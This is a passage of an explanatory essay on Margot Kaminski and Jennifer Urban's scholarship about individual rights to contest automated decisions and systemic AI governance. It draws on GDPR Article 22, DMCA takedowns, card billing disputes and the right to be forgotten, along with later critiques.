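# Individual contestation and systemic AI governance in the work of Jennifer Urban and Margot Kaminski

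## Two ways to check automated decisions, and why Kaminski wants both

Companies and public bodies increasingly let algorithms decide, or largely decide, who gets a loan, a job, a university place or a flat. The law can check such decisions in two ways. Individual contestation lets the affected person challenge a particular decision before someone who has the power to change it. Systemic governance regulates the whole decision system through audits, impact assessments and supervision by a public agency.

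Margot Kaminski is a law professor at the University of Colorado. Jennifer Urban is a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and chairs the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which has written its own rules on automated decisions. The CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November still lists her as chair. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observed that American proposals for regulating AI mostly take a systemic approach, and argued for adding an individual right to contest automated decisions. The case for combining the two predates that article and is mostly Kaminski's.

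### What an appeal catches and what an audit catches

In a hypothetical example, a company screens prospective tenants for landlords, and its software wrongly rejects 300 of 10,000 applicants in one year. Applicants can appeal to a human reviewer, but most people who lose a flat move on to the next listing. If 15 of the 300 (5%) appeal and 10 of them win, the appeals do nothing for the other 290, 285 of whom never appealed.

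An auditor, by contrast, compares the software's rejections with the applicants' real histories and might find a pattern behind the 300, such as errors clustering among people whose records come from one county court. The company repairs the fault and next year's applicants benefit. But the audit reopens none of the 300 files, and an applicant who spent the summer on a friend's sofa may never learn that there was an error. A regulator could order the company to review the old cases, but that would be an individual remedy added to the audit.

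Now suppose that the 10 successful appeals all trace to one faulty records feed. A reviewer who sees only one of the files will correct just that file, but anyone who sees all 10 has good evidence of a fault in the system, even without an audit. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article about government AI in the United States, makes the general point that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. In the screening case, this works only if somebody collects the results, and the 10 people who won their appeals don't know each other.

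Appeals can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents contest low grades that their children deserved, and win because the human reviewers are fallible too. At the screening company, if 40 correctly rejected applicants also appeal and reviewers mistakenly let 12 of them through, the appeals will have corrected 10 errors and added 12, raising the year's total from 300 to 302. The essay concludes that review has to cover the tool's overall performance as well as single cases.

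### Three reasons to regulate

Which check seems better depends on what one thinks is wrong with automated decisions. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) distinguished three kinds of concern behind the calls for regulation and argued that no single approach can address them all.

The dominant concern is instrumental. Algorithms produce error, bias and discrimination, and regulation should prevent them. People with this concern tend to favour systemic tools, and *Binary Governance* gives as examples audits, oversight boards and technical requirements that a system must meet in advance. On this view, the screening company should be judged roughly by its number of wrong rejections, so an audit that reduces them from 300 to 30 is better than an appeals desk that reduces them to 290.

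Dignitary concerns are about how a decision treats a person, even when the decision is correct. Kaminski describes several. One, which she calls largely European, is that letting a machine decide about a human being treats that person as an object. Another, with wider appeal, is that sorting people by statistical correlation fails to treat them as individuals, as when software rejects an applicant because people who resemble her on paper have missed their rent. A third, more familiar to Americans, is that profiling threatens autonomy. It narrows the choices people see, and when it is secret, it exposes them to manipulation because they don't know who is targeting them or why. *Binary Governance* connects this concern with the anger over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that targeted US voters before the 2016 election, and says that it helped motivate the California Consumer Privacy Act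 of 2018.

Justificatory concerns are about whether a decision system is legitimate, and Kaminski ties them to the rule of law. A decision-maker should act on reasons it may properly use and be able to notice when the usual reasons don't fit. Her example is a driver speeding to the hospital. A human can take the destination into account, but a machine might not recognize that it matters. The screening software has the same trouble with an applicant whose former landlord filed an eviction case against the wrong person. The filing record is accurate, so an audit for data errors could pass it.

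Kaminski concludes that only individual rights can fully address the dignitary and justificatory concerns, while the instrumental ones call for systemic regulation. She therefore proposes both a form of systemic regulation she calls collaborative governance and a set of individual due process rights. These rights are modelled on the legal principle that a person facing a serious decision is owed notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker.

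This argument should persuade someone who already thinks that dignity and legitimacy are in themselves reasons to regulate, but someone who cares only about error rates can follow every step and still choose to spend the whole budget on audits.

Even people who care about justification disagree about who should receive it. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, want companies to justify whole decision systems to regulators with the information, resources and powers to judge them, not just to isolated individuals. They define a company as accountable when it owes someone a justification and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. A rejected tenant who gets only an explanation cannot impose a sanction. A right to appeal gives her a small one, because the company may have to reverse its decision in her case, but it gives her no power over the system that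 produced the decision. Their definition therefore gives a little support to Kaminski's individual prong and much more to her systemic prong.

### Why the systemic half needs outsiders

Kaminski also makes an argument for readers who care mainly about results, which depends on how collaborative governance works. Under this approach, government and industry share the work of regulating. Firms contribute their knowledge and help settle the details, while the regulator tries to change how they make decisions internally. This is attractive for software because the firm usually knows its system far better than the regulator does, and a uniform rule may fit badly. According to *Binary Governance*, the arrangement at its best wins the cooperation of firms and still serves the public interest.

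At its worst, collaborative governance leaves firms regulating themselves. Kaminski raised this danger in a 2018 review for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. She was reviewing *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), by the technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale. They feared that an individual right to an explanation would prove a "transparency fallacy", a false sense of control over complex and far-reaching systems, and they thought the systemic tools in European law were better suited to governing algorithms. Kaminski admired their survey of those tools but objected that the tools themselves depend on transparency. Without some public oversight, industry may capture the regulatory system, or the system will at least miss feedback from civil society and outside experts. A year later, she argued more strongly that collaborative governance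 of algorithms will fail without some accountability to the public and to affected groups.

Individual rights can supply part of what is missing. A person who uses a right to see or contest a decision learns a fact about the system that the company would otherwise keep to itself. One such fact is only an anecdote, but journalists or campaigners who gather many of them can show how the system behaves, and can then provoke a market response or public shaming even if no regulator acts. *Binary Governance* adds that the public may respond more readily to individual stories of discrimination than to an agency's statistics. It also concedes that gathering them will be slow and costly and require a lot of coordination. In the screening example, a tenants' group would have to find 10 strangers, obtain their files and notice the shared records feed, while the company could find the same pattern by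 querying its own database.

Kaminski expects the two approaches to work against each other at times, and this could plausibly happen at the screening company. The company will probably write more candidly about its software's weaknesses in a document that only the regulator reads, but a rejected applicant may need that document to argue her case. Reviewers who grant exceptions one by one can make the company's decisions less consistent, which an auditor would mark down. The regulator might also see a working appeals desk and wrongly conclude that people have a remedy, when 285 of the 300 never used it.

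### The GDPR as a two-part system

Kaminski's working model is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, in force since May 2018. Much of the early legal writing on the GDPR and algorithms was about whether the law gives individuals a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) argued that this debate had obscured a much larger accountability regime. She reads the regulation as a binary system of individual rights and collaborative governance.

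Article 22, the best-known individual provision, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. A company that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give her point of view, and a right to contest the decision. The right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation. Kaminski noted in her Jotwell review that the latest official guidance seemed to accept the right anyway, on the ground that people need an explanation to contest a decision.

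The GDPR also gives individuals the right to have data about them erased, move it elsewhere, or have it corrected. Correction would be the useful right for an applicant listed in the faulty feed, who could get her entry fixed before the next landlord asks for a report.

On the systemic side, the regulation requires companies to build data protection into their products from the start and to carry out impact assessments before high-risk processing. It also encourages industry codes of conduct and certification schemes. These are collaborative tools in Kaminski's sense, since the company does much of the work and the regulator supervises.

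An impact assessment is supposed to be a conversation among the company, the regulator and third parties, such as the people affected or organisations that represent them. But according to *Binary Governance*, companies under the GDPR mostly use it internally or, at most, discuss it with regulators, and they have no general duty to publish it. Kaminski thinks this weakens both the substance and the legitimacy of the regime, and suggests that the relative weakness of civil society in the EU may partly explain the design. Freedom of information requests might make some assessments public.

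Kaminski would value individual rights in the GDPR anyway, because they protect people's dignity and require decisions to be justified. The rights therefore have a further purpose, which is to make up for the lack of public accountability in the systemic half. Even a reader interested only in error rates can accept this part of her case, though she limits it to a world "absent policy changes". If the EU made companies publish their assessments and gave outside groups a place in the process, individual rights would be much less necessary for accountability, and the case for them would rest mainly on dignity and legitimacy.

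It is also unclear whether they can do that job now. *Binary Governance* leaves open whether the information individuals obtain will be adequate. Edwards and Veale had already pointed out that the GDPR has no true class action and that the authorities enforcing it are often short of money and staff. Both problems make it harder to turn 10 separate complaints into a finding about one system.

### Impact assessments as a source of explanations

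So far, the argument has been about information passing from individuals to the people who oversee the system. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2019), by Kaminski and the European data protection scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, examines how information can pass in the other direction, through the assessment that Article 35 of the GDPR requires. Before a company begins high-risk processing, it must describe what it plans to do, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures against them. A company that does this properly has already assembled much of what a person would need to understand a decision. Kaminski and Malgieri propose that companies deliberately use the process to produce explanations, and that the law count the assessment among the "suitable" safeguards that Article 22 requires for individuals.

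They call the result "multi-layered explanations". Their conference paper *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* (2020) describes three layers: general information about the algorithm, group-level explanations, and a legal justification of the individual decision. For the screening company, the general layer would cover which records the software draws on and how it turns them into a recommendation. The group layer might show that the software rejects applicants with records from one county far more often than other applicants. The individual layer would give the grounds for rejecting this applicant and the reason the company may lawfully rely on them.

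An applicant who sees only her own file can say that her record is wrong. If the middle layer also shows her that the software rejects people from her county at an unusual rate, she can say why the record is probably wrong, and she can identify the faulty feed without first finding nine other people. Kaminski and Malgieri also describe explanation as a circular process rather than a static statement. For the screening company, this would mean feeding the results of appeals back into the next assessment, so that 10 reversals with the same cause prompt someone to investigate it.

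The company writes the assessment itself, which is the weak point. If it never tests its error rates by county, the group layer won't cover counties, and the applicant can't tell whether the company found no problem or never checked. Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that impact assessments have shortcomings and call for a model assessment for algorithms, which could at least set expectations about what to test. Publication is also a problem, because a layered explanation helps an applicant only if the company shares the layers.

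European law has since added to the individual side. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides for clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of that article with Article 22 of the GDPR, concludes that the two look alike but the newer one offers complementary protection. Kaminski and Malgieri return to the missing third parties in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, where they argue for treating affected groups as holders of rights, including forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, a renters' association could challenge the records feed itself on behalf of all 300.

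An explanation, however many layers it has, doesn't change the rejection. For that, the applicant needs someone who must hear her challenge and can act on it. Article 22 briefly grants a right to contest but doesn't specify how or how quickly a company must handle a challenge, or on what grounds the applicant should win.

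## What "The Right to Contest AI" proposes

*The Right to Contest AI* addresses that gap in Article 22. Scholars had largely neglected it while they debated the right to an explanation, and regulators had given companies no meaningful guidance on the right to contest. Kaminski and Urban ask whether American law should also have such a right, and what it would have to contain.

### The case for adding an individual right

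Kaminski and Urban begin their argument with the rule of law, counting the right to challenge a decision with significant effects among its core principles. Governments and companies now use algorithms to distribute welfare benefits, hire and fire workers, remove posts from online platforms and keep people in prison. These decisions matter as much to the people affected as they did when officials and managers made them, so people should still be able to challenge them.

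AI also makes decisions harder to challenge. Machine-learning systems can be technically inscrutable, so neither a rejected loan applicant nor the bank employee who takes her call may know what there is to dispute. The employee may also doubt the applicant from the start because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Speed and scale add to the difficulty, since a bank's software can reject 10,000 applications overnight, far more than its staff could reconsider the next day if the applicants appealed.

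American reformers preferred systemic tools and had largely ignored calls for individual due process. The trend continued after the article came out. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) described the new law as a form of risk regulation and warned that this approach "comes with baggage".

The idea had more support abroad. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, included a right to contest in its recommendations on AI, and Brazil gave people a right to request review of automated decisions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, made more detailed recommendations in 2020. According to Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions*, these call for an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. The right should also be affordable and impossible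 to waive. However, the recommendations are addressed to governments, so a rejected loan applicant cannot enforce them against a bank.

Kaminski and Urban want an individual right to contest AI decisions alongside systemic governance, and they see merit in applying that right to private companies as well as public bodies.

The inscrutability of AI decisions makes an appeal more necessary but also harder, because an applicant who can't find out why she lost has little to argue. Kaminski and Urban accept this difficulty. The right they propose comes with duties of notice and transparency, and they warn that meaningful challenges will be impossible if companies carry out those duties badly or not at all.

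### Due process without a government

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only the government, so a person can invoke it when a state agency cuts her benefits but not when a bank closes her account. A right to contest the bank's decision has to come from a statute. Since the Constitution doesn't require such a statute, the case for passing one has to rest on the reasons behind due process.

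Kaminski and Urban therefore ask whether the usual reasons for due process also support a right to contest AI. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), by researchers in Germany, cites them for the view that contestation is more than a procedural safeguard. It can uphold fairness, justice and consistency, correct errors made by opaque or biased systems, and make the system and its results more legitimate. None of these benefits depends on whether the decision-maker is a government. A false entry in a credit file, for example, does the same damage whether a bank or a housing authority relies on it.

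*The Scored Society*, which the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale published in 2014, had already drawn on the American due process tradition to propose safeguards for private scoring systems such as credit scores. They too wanted both regulators to test the systems for fairness and accuracy and individuals to be able to challenge scores that miscategorise them.

Congress already requires private companies in particular fields to hear complaints, and two of the article's four case studies are American statutes of this kind. A right to contest private decisions is therefore possible in American law. This partly answers a sceptic who asks why software should change what private parties owe each other, given that employers and lenders have long turned people down without a hearing. Whether the right should cover significant AI decisions in general is a harder question, and depends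 on how much weight one gives to the special difficulties of challenging a machine.

American due process law takes cost into account. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra procedure against the government's interest, including the expense. The Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing because he could have one afterwards. Kaminski and Urban describe their right to contest as "adapted for the digital age", and it could likewise give people much less than a trial.

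Kaminski and Urban say it is unclear how challenges would affect the savings that automation promises. The effect depends on how many people appeal. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, 5% of them appeal and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 1,670 hours, roughly one employee's working year. If half of the applicants appeal, the lender needs ten employees. It can therefore save money by making the appeal process hard to find.

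Some writers expect appeals to recover part of their cost. Lawfare argues that challenges in government can save money in the long run by leading to improvements in the system. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) objects to such trade-offs, arguing that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off by some utilitarian calculation.

### Rules, standards and grounds for winning

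Kaminski and Urban organise the ways a legislature could design a right to contest along two axes. One axis is how much detail the law specifies, and it runs from contestation rules to contestation standards. A contestation rule fixes the details in advance, such as what notice people must receive, how they complain and how long the company has to answer. A contestation standard grants the right and leaves the details to later decision-makers, who may be private companies.

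American law on online infringement contains an example of each. The legal scholar Michael Goodyear contrasts the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which sets out many requirements for platforms, with trademark law, where a court decision involving eBay requires platforms to do little more than remove a listing once they know that specific listing infringes. Platforms have had to work out most of the trademark procedure themselves.

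The other axis distinguishes procedural contestation, which gives people a process for challenging a decision, from substantive contestation, which also gives them specific grounds for the challenge. A bank can satisfy a purely procedural right by reading an appeal carefully and rejecting it, but a substantive right might require it to reverse any refusal that relied on a false record.

Combining the axes gives four archetypes, which Kaminski and Urban illustrate with four existing processes. Under their definitions, the processes fall roughly as follows.

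| | Mainly procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Contestation rule** | DMCA notice and takedown | Fair Credit Billing Act |
| **Contestation standard** | GDPR Article 22 | EU "right to be forgotten" |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

When a bank's software refuses a loan without human involvement, Article 22 lets the applicant challenge the decision with the bank. She can also complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but the company that made the decision normally reviews it first.

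The right to contest helps an applicant only if they use it. By contrast, according to Svetlichnaya, European data protection authorities read the article's restriction on fully automated decisions as a general ban, which protects people whether or not they act.

Because Article 22 lists no grounds for contesting a decision, the applicant can argue that the data were wrong or her circumstances unusual, and the bank can reply that it has looked again and stands by the refusal. Article 22 also sets no deadline, but a general rule elsewhere in the GDPR partly makes up for this. According to training material from the Academy of European Law (ERA, 2025), a company has one month to respond to a request under the regulation, plus two more in some cases. It must normally respond free of charge, and the person need not justify the request. The bank therefore has to answer fairly soon, but the deadline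 doesn't ensure a good review.

Svetlichnaya recounts that, in a 2021 opinion on consumer credit, the EU's data protection supervisor said reviewers should have the ability and authority to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant. The opinion gave no criteria for judging whether a reviewer has either. EU legislators then weakened the wording of the credit law. The draft included a right to contest the assessment, but the final 2023 directive lets consumers "request a review" of it.

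National law can make the standard more like a rule. While Britain was an EU member, its Data Protection Act 2018 required organisations to notify a person in writing of certain automated decisions that the law authorised. The person then had a month to ask the organisation to reconsider the decision or make a new one with human involvement.

Companies have mixed incentives under this system. Violations of people's GDPR rights can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But authorities will find it hard to punish inadequate reviews when nobody has defined the standard a review must meet. A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by adding a human to the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice blocked one version of this by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

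### Copyright takedowns

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, when websites were starting to host large amounts of material posted by users. Karaganis and Urban (2015), in *The Rise of Robo Notice*, explain that its takedown process offered a cheap and fairly quick way to resolve copyright claims without a lawsuit. It also gave online services steps they could follow to avoid liability, which lawyers call a safe harbour.

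A copyright holder who finds an infringing video sends the host a notice identifying the work and the video. To keep its safe harbour, the host must remove the video promptly and tell the person who posted it. That person can send back a counter-notice in which she swears, under penalty of perjury, that she believes in good faith the removal was a mistake, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host passes this on to the copyright holder and must restore the video between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the copyright holder sues.

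The host never has to decide who is right. If the dispute reaches a court, copyright law supplies the grounds for deciding it. Until then, the outcome depends on who files which form, so the process is on the procedural side of the table.

Hosts have an incentive to remove material, because ignoring a valid notice risks damages, while removing a lawful video usually risks only annoying a user. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017a)*, an entry in a database of copyright research, reports that services saw more danger in failing to comply than in removing lawful material. The services all agreed that the lack of a deterrent or remedy for mistaken notices made the problem worse.

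Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) carried out three studies to measure how this works in practice, reported in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. For one, they surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. For the other two, they and a team of graduate law researchers read random samples of takedown requests by hand. The samples came from more than 108 million requests that a public archive, Lumen, received over six months, most of them about Google's web search.

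All the requests in the main sample appeared to come from automated systems, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about 4%, the material the sender wanted removed did not match the copyrighted work. That rate would mean about 4.5 million fundamentally flawed requests across the whole archive. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the material, and about 7% raised a question of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

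The remaining sample covered Google's image search, where people mostly sent requests by hand. Seventy per cent of these requests raised serious questions about their validity. One person had sent 53% of the sample, and the researchers thought all of her requests were probably invalid. Leaving her out brings the share down to a little over a third, so questionable requests were common even with little automation.

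A questionable request is not always wrong. Google also helped fund the research, though according to the study neither funder directed it. Even so, error rates of this size should have produced many counter-notices. Services told Urban and colleagues that the procedure was impractical and seldom used. This evidence comes from interviews and doesn't show how often people used counter-notices, because the coded samples contain only takedown requests.

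The perjury declaration and the prospect of a federal lawsuit probably deter many people with good cases. Others may never learn that they have a case, because the statute's duty to notify users applies to companies that host material. A website owner whose page disappears from search results may not be told.

The volume of requests weakens the process further. Spending one minute on each of the 108 million requests would take 1.8 million hours, or about 1,800 people working full time for six months. Urban and colleagues found that most services in their study still received few enough notices for substantial human review. But services that received very large numbers of automated notices had increasingly automated their own handling, and humans did not substantially review the vast majority of automated claims.

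### Disputed card charges

The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 gives the person making the challenge a much stronger position. A cardholder charged for a sofa that never arrived has 60 days from the date the card issuer sends the statement to dispute the charge in writing. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days. Within two billing cycles, and never later than 90 days, it must either correct the account or explain in writing why it believes the charge is right.

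The statute also lists the grounds for a dispute, which include charges the cardholder didn't authorise, wrong amounts, arithmetical errors, and goods that the seller failed to deliver as agreed. Because it fixes in advance both the timetable and the grounds on which a challenge can succeed, it is a substantive contestation rule.

The card issuer decides, as the bank does under Article 22, but it has different incentives. While the dispute is open, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report it as overdue. An issuer that breaks the procedure loses up to $50 of the disputed amount, even if the charge was correct. The issuer also wants to keep its customer and can often pass the loss back to the shop under the card networks' own rules, so it may resolve disputes generously at the shop's expense.

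Not all of this would apply to AI decisions. A rejected loan applicant has no payment to withhold, and the lender may not care about losing someone it has just turned away. Card disputes also tend to concern facts that someone can check, such as whether a sofa arrived. No one can yet check a prediction that an applicant will miss payments, although they can check the records used to make it.

### The "right to be forgotten"

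In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for a Spanish man who objected that Google searches for his name still led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. The court held that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their names when the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, given the time that has passed. The GDPR later added a broader right to erasure, with specific grounds and exceptions, including an exception for freedom of expression.

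People who ask a search engine to remove a page from its results know what they have to argue, but words like "irrelevant" leave a lot to judgement, so this is a substantive contestation standard. The search engine decides first, weighing the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page. The GDPR's general deadline also applies. A person whose request fails can go to a data protection authority or a court.

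In 2022 the court ruled that someone who calls a page false must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, using whatever evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. The search engine doesn't have to investigate on its own. This keeps the process manageable for Google, but it puts the work of gathering evidence on the person challenging the page, who has fewer resources.

As with takedowns, the process largely leaves out one side. A search engine that wrongly refuses a request to delist an article may face a regulator, but the newspaper that published the article has no formal part in the initial decision, even though delisting makes the article harder to find. The same problem can arise when an AI system allocates something scarce. If a university reverses a rejection and has no spare places, another applicant may lose a place without hearing about the appeal.

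### What a working right would need

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* draws four-part guidance from Kaminski and Urban: meaningful notice, an explanation of the decision, an opportunity for human review, and a process for correcting unjust or mistaken outcomes. The case studies show how each part can fail.

Notice has to reach people when they can act on it. A card statement does this well because it arrives regularly and lists every charge. An explanation has to give the person something to dispute. The German researchers would go further and require the AI's operator to prove that the decision was fair and lawful. That would help a rejected loan applicant, who cannot test the bank's model herself.

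A human reviewer needs the time and authority to reach a different answer, and enough independence to resist automation bias. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests that private companies set up appeal units separate from the people who made the original decision, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator to hear unresolved cases. Such a unit would address a weakness of both Article 22 and card disputes, in which the company reviews its own decision. Correction should cover the faulty record as well as the refusal it caused, or the applicant may have to appeal again at the next bank.

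Kaminski and Urban make notice and transparency conditions of meaningful contestation. An individual complainant cannot secure most of these protections alone, so somebody has to check that companies provide them. Emre Bayamlıoğlu takes a similar position in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, although he treats the individual right as the core remedy. He argues that technical complexity and companies' competitive interests limit what people can learn for themselves, so he adds a second layer of transparency, in which designers make systems easier to interpret and institutions oversee and examine the algorithms.

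Regulators could also require companies to report how many people appeal, how many win and what the company changes as a result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends this kind of aggregated reporting so that the results of appeals inform the rules. The DMCA doesn't require it, and Urban and colleagues had to rely on confidential surveys and interviews to learn how services handled counter-notices.

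## Are individual rights mere procedure? Objections and replies

Scholars have criticised individual data rights for years, but few of them were responding to *The Right to Contest AI*. Edwards and Veale wrote four years before it was published. Later critics mostly discuss data rights in general, including rights to see, correct and delete data. Even a successful objection to a right to deletion may not apply to a right to contest decisions.

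### Time, knowledge and evidence

Solove (2023), in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, compares privacy rights to chores. Thousands of organisations may hold data about one person, and the data keep changing, so checking a credit file once achieves little. He cites an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take more than 200 hours a year. People also lack the knowledge to use their rights well. Someone who obtains all her own data still can't reconstruct a machine-learning decision, because the model was also trained on other people's data.

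Edwards and Veale had made a similar argument about explanations. Most people are short of time, money and expertise, and the explanations that computer scientists can produce may not fit the legal concept of an explanation. They doubted that a right to an explanation would fully remedy even some of the algorithmic scandals that had made it popular.

The point about time is weaker against contestation. A person who wants her data deleted must approach every company that might hold it, but she needs to contest a decision only when it matters and the company tells her about it. A mortgage applicant may receive three refusals in a year. A job seeker rejected by 200 automated systems is closer to the situation Solove describes.

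Evidence on how often people use existing rights is mixed. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, puts American credit-report disputes at about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers, or 4%. That rate seems reasonable given a 2013 government finding, cited by Solove, that about 5% of consumers had a credit-report error serious enough to raise their borrowing costs, although the people who file disputes may not be the ones with serious errors. Stewart puts requests to see data under the GDPR at only two to five a year per 1,000 people. One possible reason for the gap is that American lenders must notify people they turn down because of a credit report, which gives those people a reason to check it.

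In *Governing Data*, Urban (2026) offers a technical answer to the problem of scale. Californians can now send a single deletion request to every data broker registered with the state, and a 2025 law requires browsers to include a setting that sends websites a request not to sell or share the user's data. These tools work because the requests are alike. A challenge to a decision depends on the facts of the person's case, so she still has to find out and show what went wrong.

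### Evidence in 168 legal cases

Stewart's main study suggests how much that last step matters. He collected 168 disputes from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025 in which an algorithm played a material part in a harmful decision. They came from legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, journalism and advocacy groups, and covered fields such as employment, credit, housing and criminal justice.

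He then coded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant the system's inputs and outputs plus either its logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs or patterns in aggregate data. He counted a judgment, an injunction, a formal regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a win.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open | Win rate in resolved cases |
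|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Stewart describes two gates. Challengers first need evidence, then a law that makes the defendant liable for what the evidence shows. Explanations did little to help challengers through the first gate. Those with evidence won more than 90% of the time whether the explanation they received was detailed, partial or missing, while all four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. These results support Edwards and Veale's doubts about explanation and fit Kaminski and Urban's warning that contestation fails without real transparency.

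Stewart's data can't establish that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case is more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed, so he calls his findings diagnostic. Only 11 resolved cases lacked access, and his main table lists 10 losses among them while another lists 12. He coded all the cases himself, though he rechecked 50 of them two weeks later and mostly reached the same answers. Every case in the sample began with a complaint, so the sample leaves out people who never complain, the group Solove worries about most.

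Institutions did especially well, and litigants with the most resources, such as government agencies, had evidence in every resolved case. In 2023, for example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software screened out older applicants. Stewart attributes the result to patterns across many applicants, which an audit could also have found. But according to the commission's complaint, the case began when a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The applicant's experiment gave the commission something to investigate, much as Kaminski hopes individual challenges will.

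Stewart would make that experiment a right. A rejected applicant could submit up to about 50 altered versions of her application and see whether the score changed. In his example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old woman a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer then has to justify the difference. Stewart proposes standard tests that run automatically on request, but he accepts that most people may still need professional help.

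### Whether a human should review the decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions what a challenger should ask for. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about decisions by the state, he considered accuracy, participation, individual treatment and effects on other people, among other grounds, and concluded that none justifies a general right to have a human decide. He argued that people would usually be better served by a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that they could enforce in court.

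In statistics, a tool is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. Suppose a bank's software gives each of 1,000 applicants a 10% chance of default. If about 100 would default, the software is calibrated for that group. But if the bank refuses all 1,000, it turns away about 900 people who would have repaid, and an applicant can't learn from the software's calibration whether she is one of them.

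A human reviewer can help someone by learning something the software doesn't know, such as that an old debt belonged to her former husband. But a reviewer who only second-guesses the score may add errors, and Solove quotes Kaminski's own warning that such errors can harm other people.

Huq's proposal is more compatible with contestation than his title suggests. An individual must also bring a claim to enforce his right. Kaminski and Urban want people to be able to challenge a machine's decision afterwards, which doesn't require a human to make the original decision. The remedy remains in dispute. For the applicant with the wrongly recorded debt, correcting the record and running the software again might be enough, but when the software can't represent someone's circumstances, a person needs to consider them.

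### Harms that no single claimant represents

Even with better evidence and better reviewers, each person would still be arguing about her own case, which may miss the harm. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, explains why with a hypothetical company, TattooView AI, that sells gang-tattoo recognition software to police. Adam, a former gang member, willingly posts photos of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. TattooView AI buys the website and trains its software on the photos. Police then use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

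Adam has no complaint, and stronger rights over his data wouldn't help Ben. Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Privacy law mostly deals with vertical relations. But companies collect data largely for the horizontal ones, because they can apply what they learn about one person to everyone who resembles him. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* therefore calls for democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate, and treats the inequality that data use can produce as a harm in its own right.

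The right to contest a decision fits this example better than most data rights do, because it belongs to the person the decision affects, whoever supplied the data. Ben could argue that his tattoo has nothing to do with a gang. But he would have to know that software had picked him out, and if he won, the police could keep using the software against everyone else with the tattoo. Solove draws a similar contrast between data rights and constitutional rights, since a successful free-speech challenge can strike down a law for everyone, while a successful deletion request usually changes one person's record.

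Kaminski and Malgieri accept much of this criticism. They describe how recent American and European law has turned towards giving affected groups a part in governing AI and data. They also suggest ways for groups to use existing individual rights together. Their group right to contest would let people with Ben's tattoo challenge the inference itself.

But a group that exists only because a model sorts people by tattoo may have no organisation, and its members may not know they belong to it. People affected by the software can also want opposite things. Adam wants it to work, and so may neighbours who are afraid of gangs. A hearing between Ben's group and the company would not obviously include Adam or these neighbours, while the institutions Viljoen has in mind would weigh all these interests.

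### Procedure and limits on conduct

A group right to contest is still a procedure, and critics accuse much data law of proceduralism, meaning that it requires companies to follow steps without limiting what they may do. Ignacio Cofone makes this case in *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023). He argues that companies mostly carry out data protection law's mandatory rules as procedures, and that the resulting checklist compliance burdens companies but still protects people too little. He wants substantive rules that address systemic harms and don't depend on users' consent, along with liability when harm occurs.

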